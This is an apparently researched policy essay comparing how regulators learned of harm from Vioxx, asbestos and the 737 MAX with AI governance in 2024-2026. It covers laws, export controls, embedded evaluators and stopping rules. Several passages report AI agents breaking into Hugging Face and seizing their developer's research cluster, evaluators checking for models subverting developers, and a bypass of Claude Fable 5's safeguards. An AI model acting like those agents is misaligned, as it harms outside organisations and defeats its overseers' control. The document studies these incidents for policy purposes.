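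Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's standard of proof. The agency approved a drug only when it was 95% certain that the drug worked, and then treated the drug as safe until it was 95% certain otherwise. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. He also complained that the office that had approved Vioxx had the power to act against the drug, while his own safety office could only try to persuade that office. Graham was a party to the dispute, and CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004) reports that Merck's chief executive defended the company's handling of the withdrawal. A lower standard for proving harm would also have removed some useful drugs by mistake. But regulators had intermediate options, such as banning the high dose, as Graham thought they should have.

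### Asbestos

Asbestos is a cheap, fireproof mineral fibre that builders and manufacturers used throughout the twentieth century. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces the warnings to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was harming workers. By 1918, some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for factories that processed asbestos. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that workers in one such factory had a high risk of lung cancer, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999.

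The ban came 101 years after the first warning. Not all of that time should count as delay, because an inspector's observations in 1898 could not have justified a complete ban. But the ban still came 39 years after the mesothelioma findings.

Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after exposure. Employers knew who worked with asbestos but had little reason to track workers' health after they left, when most of the cancers developed. Nobody counted the builders, electricians and family members who breathed the dust elsewhere. The ban could not remove asbestos already in buildings or lungs. Annual mesothelioma deaths in Britain continued to rise after 1999 and reached about 2,500 in the 2010s.

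The agency chose asbestos because the early warnings proved right, so the case does not show how often such warnings are right. Its second volume, published in 2013, examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were. The result is more striking because critics had already singled out those 88 cases, but it still does not show what proportion of all warnings are false alarms.

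### Near misses and the Boeing 737 MAX

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

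The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics about things that nearly went wrong. It now receives about 100,000 a year. The space agency NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional breaches that people report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and separate rules require people to report accidents.

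The near-miss reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how common a problem is, but they can reveal a hazard before anybody dies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that reporting works better when those who report share the regulator's interest in reducing the risk, or when the law protects them. Pilots have both reasons to report, since they are on board and have legal protection. An AI developer shares some of a regulator's concerns, but usually bears little of the harm its users do to others.

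The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manual. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault and landed safely, but left important details out of their report. The next day, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people.

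Within ten days, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-to-45-year lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the European Union the day after, and the United States on 13 March. The FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

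Aviation has unusually good evidence. A crash is immediately obvious, flight recorders preserve much of what happened, and airlines count every flight. Public investigators examine the wreckage, and a single order can ground every aircraft of a type in a country. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took 135 days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash to ground the aircraft, partly because it expected pilots to cope once they knew about the fault. Boeing had also known since 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of these aircraft, but told the FAA only after the first crash. The 737 MAX had been certified before it carried passengers, so approval before sale did not remove the need to learn quickly afterwards.

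### What made learning timely

| | Medicines | Asbestos | Airliners | Hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Manufacturers, doctors and health services | Employers and insurers | Airlines, manufacturers and public investigators | Developers for use; many others for its effects |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes for manufacturers | Mostly not while evidence was building up | Yes for accidents; voluntary for most near misses | Only for some serious incidents in a few places |
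| Is the number of users known? | Roughly, from prescriptions | No | Yes, for every flight | To the developer, which may not publish it |
| Can it be recalled? | Yes, but some harm remains | No | Yes, by grounding | Yes, within hours |
| When does harm show? | Days to years | Decades | Usually at once | Seconds to years |

Regulators learned of harm in time, or nearly in time, when it appeared soon and was hard to mistake for something else, and when an outside body had both the evidence and a count of the people exposed. They also needed a product they could withdraw and officials willing to withdraw it before the proof was complete. Reporting was compulsory for Vioxx, its sales were roughly known and it was easy to recall. Regulators still did not act in time, because heart attacks are common, which made the drug's effect hard to recognise, and because the FDA waited for a kind of proof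 that took years to produce.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The hardest cases for AI resemble those for medicine, because self-harm, delusions and unemployment all existed before chatbots, just as heart attacks existed before Vioxx. The records that could show whether a product caused the harm take years to assemble. The British medical database that Moslemzadeh and colleagues used had taken more than a decade to build by the time Vioxx went on sale.

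Unlike medicines, AI has no approval trial, so critics object that its developers test products on the public in a way drug makers may not. The lack of a trial also leaves regulators with less evidence. The Vioxx trials were flawed, but they had control groups, and a difference between trial groups first revealed the danger. Once an AI system has been released, regulators usually have no control group to compare with its users.

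AI models also change much faster than medicines. A Vioxx tablet was the same in 2004 as in 1999, so every year of use added to the evidence about one product. Developers can alter a hosted model within weeks. If four versions of Vioxx had each been on sale for six months of the two years that Moslemzadeh and colleagues needed, each version would have had a quarter of the data and a margin of error about twice as wide. The study's strongest early result was a risk 3.9 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.9 to 8.3. For a single version, the lower end would fall to about 0.9, so even a fourfold risk could no longer be clearly distinguished from chance. Researchers could combine the versions only by assuming that the hazard had stayed the same.

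The American form for reporting a drug reaction includes questions about the dose, the dates, the reason for treatment, whether the problem eased when the patient stopped the drug and whether it returned when treatment resumed. Few of these questions have an obvious equivalent for an AI model, because people use the same model for purposes as different as tax advice and companionship.

A developer's logs show how people use a product in more detail than anything a drug regulator has. A log records what the user asked, what the model replied and when, whereas a prescription does not show whether the patient took the pills. But logs usually lack the outcome, which medical records contain. Developers also share little of what they have. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which the lowest average score, 15%, was for information about how people use models and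 with what effects.

The main advantage of a hosted model is that its developer can change it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Grounding the 737 MAX kept airlines from flying it for 20 months, and withdrawing Vioxx left patients looking for another painkiller. If a regulator can restore last month's model within a day, a mistaken intervention does much less harm, so weaker evidence can justify it. Open-weight models lack this advantage because their copies, like asbestos in a wall, stay where people have put them.

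## How long governments take to act on evidence

Few governments can order a developer to restore last month's model, even if the change would be easy. They usually have to pass a law first, and the law then takes time to come into force. Evidence from a staged release therefore arrives in time only if governments can do all of this before use of the new model becomes entrenched.

| Case | First harm or warning | Public evidence | First official step | Binding rule | In effect |
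|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots and teenage suicide (California) | February 2024: a 14-year-old in Florida dies | October 2024: his mother sues Character.AI | January 2025: a state senator introduces SB 243 | 13 October 2025: the governor signs it | 1 January 2026 |
| Sexualised images made with Grok (EU) | Late December 2025 | Within days, on the social network X | 8 January 2026: the European Commission orders X to keep its documents | July 2026: a ban enters the AI Act | 2 December 2026 |
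| Biased hiring software (EU AI Act) | 2015: Amazon finds that a trial recruiting program marks down women | October 2018: Reuters reports it | February 2020: white paper; April 2021: proposal | August 2024 | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| AI agents that break into other companies (California) | May 2026: OpenAI staff notice agents reaching the internet | July 2026: Hugging Face and OpenAI announce the intrusion | September 2026: the attorney general announces an investigation | None by 20 November 2026 | None |
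| Claude Fable 5 (US) | June 2026: a company reports a way past its safeguards | None published | 12 June 2026: a private letter | The same letter | The same day; lifted on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 (US) | No reported incident | None published | June 2026: a request to limit release | None; OpenAI complied with the request | 26 June; ended on 9 July |

Governments acted in all of these cases, so the cases probably make governments look faster than they usually are. The Amazon program is an early public example of a fault that the AI Act's rules for hiring software address, but it did not cause the Act.

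### How many models pass by

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one index and records which model has the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The 16 leads that had ended by then lasted an average of 49 days.

The seven-week figure overstates how often the technology changes in ways that matter to a regulator. Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and it counts all companies together. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the steps have also become smaller as they have become more frequent. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 259 days, with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 in between, or about nine weeks per model. Even at that pace, a rule that took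 three years would arrive after about 17 successors to the model that prompted it.

| Span | Length | Changes of the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| First known death to SB 243 in effect | 22 months | about 14 |
| Lawsuit over that death to SB 243 in effect | 14 months | about 9 |
| Grok images to the EU ban in effect | 11 months | about 7 |
| AI Act proposal to the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models (August 2026) | 5 years 3 months | at least 17 |
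| AI Act proposal to the main high-risk duties (December 2027) | 6 years 7 months | about 29, if the pace holds |
| Hugging Face intrusion to California's recommendations | 4 months | nearly 3 |
| Release of Fable 5 to its restriction | 3 days | 0 |

The two AI Act figures leave out changes before GPT-4 because the index does not cover earlier models. Except for Fable 5, the other figures are the elapsed time divided by 49 days.

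A rule can remain useful after many new models have been released. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind young users regularly that they are talking to a machine, and these duties apply as well to the fourteenth model as to the first. Rules that list particular dangers become outdated sooner. California's 2025 law defining reportable AI incidents did not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened just over six months after the law took effect.

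### Scandals, calendars and bills already under way

Character.AI is a service on which people talk to invented characters. The boy's death in February 2024 became public only when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company almost eight months later. A senator introduced the bill about three months after the lawsuit, the legislature and governor took more than eight months to approve it, and it took effect 11 weeks later. Nearly two-thirds of the time from the boy's death to the law taking effect came after the evidence was public. The starting point for this count is uncertain, because in September 2025 another family sued over the death of a 13-year-old in Colorado in November 2023.

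The lawsuit put the subject on the agenda, and California's legislative calendar set most of the timetable after that. Members introduce most bills early in the year, the governor decides on the last of them by mid-October, and ordinary laws take effect on 1 January. Statistics played little part. On 27 October 2025, two weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he feared it would amount to a ban.

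SB 243 came while change was still fairly easy. Its duties were light, and Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Under the timing condition, the state acted before entrenchment (*L*) but well after the first harm (*H*). The law did not end disputes over chatbot harm, and by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT does to children and adults, the Associated Press reports.

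Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, and users asked it to undress women and children in other people's photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. People noticed almost immediately because the pictures appeared on a public network. X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026 and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes the following week.

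The EU was able to follow quickly partly because a bill to amend the AI Act was already under negotiation. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, mainly to simplify and postpone companies' duties. After the scandal broke, the European Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI systems that make such images. Without the bill, they would have had to wait for a new proposal from the Commission. Britain acted even faster because its Parliament had already made it a crime to create intimate images of people without their consent. The government only had to bring the offence into force, which it did in February 2026.

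The law that sped up the ban also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. It had judged the evidence sufficient in 2021, so a shortage of evidence was not the problem. The delay may still make change more expensive, because more employers will have built their recruitment around such software by December 2027.

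The AI Act also shows that AI can develop faster than lawmakers can regulate it. The 2021 proposal dealt with systems built for particular purposes. Lawmakers settled most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT opened in November 2022, and the Commission could not fine the models' developers until August 2026. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to halt ChatGPT in the country within two weeks of a March 2023 fault at OpenAI that exposed some users' data. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after making changes.

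### California after the Hugging Face intrusion

Evidence about the agents was unusually good. Outside investigators published their account within six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and in August, Engadget reported, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law. On 4 September three state legislators who had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on a common pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as expecting AI's progress "to exceed the current speed of government action". They did not want a pact to replace legislation. The company, the legislators and the governor all wanted stronger rules, but four months after the attack there were still no new rules.

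Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint of 16 November against OpenAI relies on two legal grounds that are not specific to AI: California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes his claim that the incident "was entirely foreseeable". The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI acknowledged as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could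 count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a false statement reached, but the court orders matter more than the penalties.

A lawsuit can address conduct that legislators did not anticipate, so it is useful when technology changes faster than the law. But it has serious limits as regulation, because a ruling binds only the defendants, and other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems. OpenAI disputes the case, and a ruling could take years.

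On 18 November, California's governor published recommendations that a state agency had drawn up with four outside experts under an executive order he signed in September. The recommendations would replace company-designed safeguards with state standards and outside testing, and would let officials halt a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not binding, and the state does not yet have this emergency power (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

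Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. At the recent pace, the leading model would have changed about 11 times by then. An urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses, can take effect at once. Whether the legislature uses that procedure will depend on votes, since nobody is waiting for further evidence about the attack.

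Politics also affected which harms the plan covers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom promoted the plan in Washington and is widely expected to run for president. The recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk and leave out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health. The panel's members argue that licensed auditors who start with catastrophic risk could later test for other harms. Even so, harms that build up slowly may have to wait, since in these cases a dramatic event moved a subject up the agenda.

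### The restrictions of June 2026

The American federal government acted fastest, although it had previously done little to regulate frontier models. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their strongest models for voluntary review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards that limit help with hacking. A government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around those safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

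At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for all customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that firms whose software automatically calls the newest model could lose service without having chosen to depend on that model.

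Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic says it saw a demonstration in which the bypass method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but the government published no evidence, so outsiders could not check either account.

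Export controls were also a poor fit for the hazard, because a method for getting past safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the move raised legal questions about whether such controls can govern access to AI at all. Officials seem to have used the power they had. The Commerce Department eased the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all of them on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. NDTV Profit reports that neither side described the technical changes that secured the reversal.

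OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of government-approved customers. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, describes the aim as letting intelligence agencies find threats before hostile users gained access. A regulator might want this arrangement if it hoped to learn from a small group first. Nobody had published criteria for choosing the customers. OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

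Two days later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. The review had covered what hostile customers might do with the product, but the damage came from OpenAI's own tests. Quick action therefore did not make up for knowing little about where the danger was. A review that included the company's internal testing might have found the alert of 27 June, which came one day after the limited launch.

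### What acting early can cost

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thinks the government's security concerns are legitimate but its method is harmful. In his June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's view, he argues that the voluntary review had become compulsory licensing, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since both companies got permission within three weeks. His complaint that nobody knew the requirements has proved more accurate, because the terms of Anthropic's return remained vague.

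Ball thinks restrictions also stop the learning they are meant to allow time for. He argues that developers improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use their models, and that "you cannot purely think your way to safety". The experience of GPT-3 and GPT-4o supports him on common faults, but gives him little support on rare misuse by skilled attackers, who leave few traces in records of ordinary use. He adds that limiting strong models to a few approved organisations would concentrate power in groups that already have plenty, including the government.

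Delay is expensive for developers, who recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If a model leads for 49 days, a restriction as long as the 18 days imposed on Fable 5 takes up more than a third of that time. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit said the shutdown also gave Chinese open-source developers time to close the gap. If users moved to those models, regulators would lose information too.

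Anthropic's main objection is to the standard. It suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and said that withdrawing every model with a limited weakness of this kind "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The argument is sound within limits, because a test that every model fails cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A usable standard would have to consider how much extra harm the weakness makes possible, and the government did not publish that evidence.

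Thin evidence can still justify a short restriction. Suppose suspending a model for three weeks costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the warning is right. On average, the suspension is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. If the restriction were instead a law that took three years to repeal, it would cost about $5 billion at the same rate, which is more than the damage it could prevent even if the warning were certain. So the case for acting early depends heavily on how easily officials can undo the decision. The federal government reversed its restrictions on Fable 5 in 18 days, while the EU took about eight months from proposal to law to postpone duties whose standards were not ready.

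Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, accept both sides of the evidence dilemma, and add that governments need a long time to build expert staff and legal powers. They advise governments to start building this capacity now and to postpone heavy restrictions. They believe taxpayers would bear most of the cost and the burden on companies would be negligible. The June restrictions support their argument about staff. Ball writes that senior officials had dismissed a new head of the government's AI testing centre within days, and that most of its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. The government had few people able to judge whether to switch off a model used around the world, though it had the power to do so in an afternoon.

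Winter and Bullock also want legal definitions that officials can update without waiting for a new statute. Ball thought a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. If he is right, technical thresholds written into law will usually apply to models that have already been replaced. But officials could also change these definitions under pressure from a company or a president, so the approach works well only if they have to give reasons that a court can review.

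## Ways to get the evidence sooner

Governments can reduce the time they need under the timing condition by collecting evidence before a crisis forces them to decide. The main proposals differ in which of the five premises they fix and which stage they speed up.

| Proposal | Premises it mainly repairs | Stage it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure that outsiders verify | Disclosure | Verification |
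| Incident reports from training, testing and internal use | Visibility, disclosure | Detection |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Visibility, disclosure | Detection and verification |
| Staged release with written stopping rules | Early signs, timely action | Decision |
| Controlled experiments and randomised rollouts | Visibility, early signs | Verification |
| Researcher access and cohort studies | Disclosure, early signs | Verification |
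| Temporary rules with review dates | Timely action | Verification and decision |

### Trust but verify

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier AI. In their June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems and safety practices, and outsiders would check it using independent evaluations, disclosures from protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release.

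They also counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, because a government that accepts only observed harm has to wait for it to happen. Like Casper and colleagues, they wanted rules that produce information. They expected that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that harm reports uncover, which would save the time needed to create new powers. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025) quotes their warning that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

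SB 53 put part of this design into law. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published guidance on carrying it out, written by a team led by Scott Singer, with Ziosi among his twelve co-writers. It focuses on early choices that will shape the system for years, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and his co-writers consider SB 53 insufficient. They want California to build up its capacity for outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

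California is further behind on the verification half of the design, which requires scarce experts, than on the disclosure half, which requires some paperwork from companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom was still asking state agencies in September how to require independent checks of the frameworks that companies already had to publish.

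### Reports from training and testing

The same order asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", because SB 53 had not covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Engadget reported that OpenAI had already asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI's proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) would require a developer to notify an affected organisation promptly if, during development or testing, a model got past that organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

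This duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have covered the alert of 27 June, when no outsider was yet known to have suffered harm, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster in July. The duty is also to tell the victim, whereas a regulator needs to hear about incidents at several companies to see a weakness they share. Lehane separately supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

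The expert panel that advised Newsom recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of the current 15 days, according to CalMatters. If the June alert had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, a day after its agents began to compromise Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the state 12 days before the attack.

A shorter deadline helps only if the company knows what has happened. OpenAI learned of its agents' role from the victim, so a duty to monitor matters at least as much as a duty to report. Lehane writes that OpenAI now monitors complete records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. A law could require the same of every large developer. The main drawback would be the time companies and officials spend on false alarms, which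 depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders permanent access like that of employees. The team would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its own safety practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,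 Proposes Three-Step Plan*). These evaluators could see models that companies have not released, and regulators would depend less on companies' willingness to publish bad news.

Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, the organisation that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from those of Apollo Research, another testing group, at OpenAI.

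| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague on the risk team | Pre-approved staff; if others approach the team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it cannot share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
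| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, one of the four firms, has OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience.

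Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Her objection fits the Hugging Face attack, in which two groups of staff each knew only part of what was happening. An outsider who could read both groups' discussions might have put the two parts together, while one restricted to a list of approved researchers probably would not have. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

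Time is another constraint. After the attack, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", in a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the quotation is the investigator's own. Longer stays would help, but few people have the skills to do this work, and a handful of companies all need them. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money may be a smaller obstacle than expertise.

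According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator and have legal powers. METR, one of the evaluators, is at Anthropic by invitation, and officials learn only what it publishes unless the parties agree otherwise.

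### Licensed verifiers and California's proposed powers

SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, is a step towards making outside checks official. Before it passed, California Assembly committee staff described a state commission that would publish standards for assessing AI systems. Minimum standards would test whether a system meets California law, and advanced standards would test whether it goes well beyond the law. The commission would designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and rules for their independence.

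*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests making such checks comparable by using four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if somebody tries to deceive the auditor. A regulator could use the levels to judge how much to trust a clean result. Even the best current assessments of AI companies fall short of those in established industries, where auditors rely heavily on non-public information.

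The November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory through training, development and release. They would also give the state much stronger powers.

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Standards | The state, instead of each company, sets baseline rules for safety, security and transparency |
| Auditors | The state licenses them, can revoke licences and might assign them to companies; they give regulators their unredacted findings |
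| Emergencies | Officials can order a shutdown on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| AI that improves AI | Developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state can cap the practice |
| Whistleblowers | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

According to UA.News, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger passes, and then investigate what happened. If the legislature enacts these powers, decision and enforcement would take days instead of years.

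### Stopping rules written beforehand

Medical researchers often decide in advance what would make them end a trial early, and ask an independent board to apply the rule. In July 2002, researchers halted a large American trial of hormone therapy, part of the Women's Health Initiative, about five years into a planned eight and a half. They stopped because breast cancer cases had crossed the agreed limit, and since that limit was set beforehand, nobody had to argue during the trial about how many cases were too many.

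A developer could do the same when it widens access to a model, using the rule of three to set the pace. If the first stage passes without serious harm, a second stage with ten times as many people could still seriously harm up to 30 of them, while one with twice as many could harm about six. A slow first stage costs the developer some revenue but limits the worst plausible result of each step.

The rule also has to account for repeated checks. A team that tests for harm every week at the usual 5% threshold has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks, even if the model is harmless. Trial statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at the early checks.

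Several AI companies already have something similar for development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists commitments to halt work if a dangerous ability emerges before suitable protections are ready. OpenAI acted on such a threshold in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that it temporarily slowed work after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its own policy. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and interpreted the evidence itself, and no outside board could overrule the responders who let the hacking test continue on 27 June.

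### The novice trial

A controlled experiment is often a faster and safer way to learn whether AI makes a crime possible than waiting for a criminal to try it. The clearest example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. From June to August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet, then set them tasks that together modelled a method of producing a virus.

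In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the whole series, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people finished. With groups of this size, the researchers could reliably have detected a rise from about 7% to about 23%, but would probably have missed a doubling.

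The results were also out of date when they appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the experiment was still running, and at the recent pace the leading model would have changed about five times between the first session and publication. A null result for an old model does not show that newer models are harmless.

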